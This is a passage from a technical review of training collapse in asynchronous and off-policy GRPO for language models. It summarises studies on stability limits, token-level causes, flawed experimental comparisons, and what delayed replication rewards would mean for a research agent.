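Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, looked for a rule that predicts collapse. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using plain GRPO, and sent the updated model to the answer-writing machines every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Whether a run collapsed depended on

updates between refreshes × learning rate,

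where the learning rate sets the size of each update. In the main experiments, every run with a product of at most 1.6 millionths was stable, and every run with a product of at least 3.2 millionths collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore meant halving the learning rate.

The timing of a collapse followed a different rule. Runs that collapsed did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 32 millionths, whatever the refresh interval. At a learning rate of one millionth, this took 32 updates, and at a tenth of that rate it took 320. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and a rising reward does not show that a run is stable. Runs with a refresh every 32 updates and even lower learning rates lasted about 1,400 updates without collapsing. Qwen3-8B followed the same rule, with a limit twice as high.

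The product measures roughly how far the model can move between writing an answer and learning from it. Song and colleagues suggest that stale answers can push the model further in the direction it is already moving. Their theory puts an upper bound on the size of this push, but has to assume that the push reinforces the movement.

Tian and colleagues traced collapse to particular parts of the text. With loose clipping and stale answers, it happened as follows:

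1. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in below-average answers. Since the answers come from the same old model for hundreds of updates, it suppresses the same kinds of text again and again.
2. Some token in such an answer eventually becomes less than a ten-thousandth as likely as before. The current model would now almost never write the text up to that point.
3. GRPO weights each later token only by the change in that token's own probability. It goes on making substantial updates to text that the model would hardly ever reach.

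Training still collapsed when Tian and colleagues removed only the very unlikely tokens, but it stayed stable when they instead removed the other tokens that came after the first very unlikely one. This is a practical example of the error that token-by-token weights leave uncorrected.

### Signs of collapse, and what postpones it

The obvious sign of training failure is a sudden, severe fall in reward after a period of improvement. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs at a lag of eight, the test score reached about 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

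Other signs of trouble can be measured without rewards. Yang and colleagues saw spikes in the difference between the probabilities that the old and current models gave to the same tokens. Tian and colleagues saw the ratio of these probabilities fall sharply on below-average answers. According to *BAPO* (2025), staler data makes a model's output lose variety faster. Song and colleagues tested whether similarity in direction between successive updates could warn of a collapse, but in runs close to the stability limit, the similarity rose only around the time of the collapse.

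Replication delays would hide the most obvious sign of collapse. If the agent in the running example collapsed, it would file another 1,800 claims before the first verdicts on its bad ones arrived. Until then, its developers would have to rely on signs in the model's probabilities and on quick checks such as automated reproduction.

The available corrections limit how far an update can move the model, discard the most misleading old text, or refresh the answers more often. Another method, from *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025), is for models that do not write strictly from left to right. It compares the old policy with a fixed target instead of the current model, so the weights do not become more extreme during training. Training stayed largely stable with 24 updates on each batch.

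### Are the comparisons fair?

Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, shows how easily a comparison of this kind can go wrong. Pan tested a new method called SAN, which does not use the old model's probabilities, against truncated importance weights. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the task was grade-school mathematics, and the answer-writing copy was refreshed every 64 or 96 updates. SAN won every comparison at first. Pan then found four faults in the setup:

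- In the runs meant to use clipping, the software compared the current model with itself instead of the old model, so clipping never took effect.
- Three runs with truncated weights were supposed to use different data orders but all used the same one.
- In a second training program, a queue meant to delay the data gave the model the same first batch for 33 updates in a row.
- Two variants of SAN used different formulas from the ones in the draft paper.

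With a refresh every 96 updates, runs with correctly configured truncated weights ended at 76–79% accuracy, about the same as the SAN variant, while GRPO without a correction ended at 10–28%. In the second program, fixing the queue raised accuracy with truncated weights from complete failure to about 68%, while SAN reached 75–77%. Pan recommends logging the probability ratio against the model that actually generated the data, counting distinct batches, and comparing methods seed by seed. These runs lasted only 100 updates, so with a refresh every 96, nearly all the answers came from the original model.

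A different problem arises when stale answers come from harder questions. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps several versions of a model running so that long answers can finish under the version that began them. The system used answers up to three versions old. In its logs, 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of answers one version old.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to question difficulty. Harder questions lead to longer answers, which are more likely to finish after an update. The median stale answer was 47% longer, and when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point in every group.

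That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because it measured each question's difficulty by the share of correct answers among the same 16 attempts. If staleness had made the answers worse, the question would have moved to a harder group. A better argument is that the model improved by only 0.113 percentage points per training step, so answers three steps old should be at most about 0.34 points worse. In a separate test with the same limit, the system's reward over 100 steps also stayed close to that of ordinary training.

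Replication verdicts could mislead in the same way, because the oldest ones will come mostly from slow laboratory work. To measure the effect of age, an operator should compare claims of the same type and assign the types before any verdicts arrive.

Zheng et al., Tian et al. and Yang et al. all report the score of each run's best saved version, so a run that later collapsed can still look good. Zheng et al. also compare M2PO trained on stale answers with GRPO trained on fresh ones. M2PO might do better still on fresh answers, and this comparison would not reveal that loss from staleness.

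### From updates to months

The next table converts staleness into approximate time. Li and colleagues report 28 seconds per update for PACE. The figure for DORA is calculated from its speed on 128 processors. Zheng and colleagues give no timings, so their row uses the speeds at which Tian and colleagues ran M2PO.

| Experiment | Staleness | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 updates | 4 minutes |
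| Hu and colleagues | 3 versions, or about 48 updates | 30 minutes |
| Zheng and colleagues | 256 updates | 1–4 hours |
| Tian and colleagues, four sets of answers | 1,024 updates | 3–13 hours |
| Tian and colleagues, one set of answers | 4,096 updates | 18 hours |
| Running example | depends on training | 9 months, or about 6,600 hours |

Nine months is more than 350 times as long as the longest of these lags. But the number of updates in that time can be small or extremely large, depending on what the developers do with the model while they wait.

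| Training during the nine months | Staleness in updates |
|---|---|
| On verdicts only, 144 per update | about 13 |
| On verdicts only, one per update | 1,800 |
| On other rewards, one update every 28 seconds | about 840,000 |

The 144 is the number of answers per update in Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B. An agent that learned only from verdicts in batches of that size would face a lag well within the range researchers have tested. It would make only about 70 updates in five years, but Qwen3-30B took a similar number of rounds to learn to propose research ideas that ran reliably.

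Song and colleagues' rule suggests a stricter limit. The highest stable total in their longer runs, adding up the learning rate over every update in a refresh interval, was about 2.6 millionths. If the same limit applied to a nine-month lag, the agent's total over the 51 months in which it receives verdicts could be at most about 15 millionths, however often it updates. The 3-billion-parameter Llama used 112 millionths in one of its stable runs, so the agent's weights could move only about an eighth as far. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the intervals of 8 to 32 updates at which the rule was measured. The rule also applies to plain GRPO, and corrected methods should allow more.

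### When the reward itself is late

Some findings should carry over to replication. A model can still learn from old answers, but they do more harm the more the model has changed since it wrote them. Developers can measure that change without waiting for verdicts. Training on an old policy's failures also needs more care than training on its successes, because repeatedly suppressing old text caused the collapse in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

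The remedy might not work after a change of model, however. The new model would probably give at least one token in almost any long claim an extremely low probability. The rule would then discard nearly all the failed claims and keep the successful ones, so the agent would learn almost entirely by imitating old successes.

The experiments also differ from replication in ways that correcting for an old policy does not address. Zheng and colleagues' model had scored answers to learn from at every update, because the first 256 updates used answers from the original model. An agent with a nine-month lag has no verdicts at the start. A mathematics answer also keeps the same score whenever it is scored, whereas a claim's chance of replicating can change with replicators' methods and standards. Finally, each run updated a single model throughout, while developers may replace a research agent's model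 before its verdicts arrive.

Spotify's recommendation system, described earlier, learned from a reward that took about two months to arrive, but its task was more like estimating the success rates of strategies than updating a language model.

Researchers could study late rewards without waiting months. They could hide the scores of a model's mathematics answers for several thousand updates, train it on other tasks in the meantime, and then release the scores in the order the model wrote the answers. Repeating the experiment but replacing the model halfway would show whether any of these corrections still help when a different model earned the rewards.
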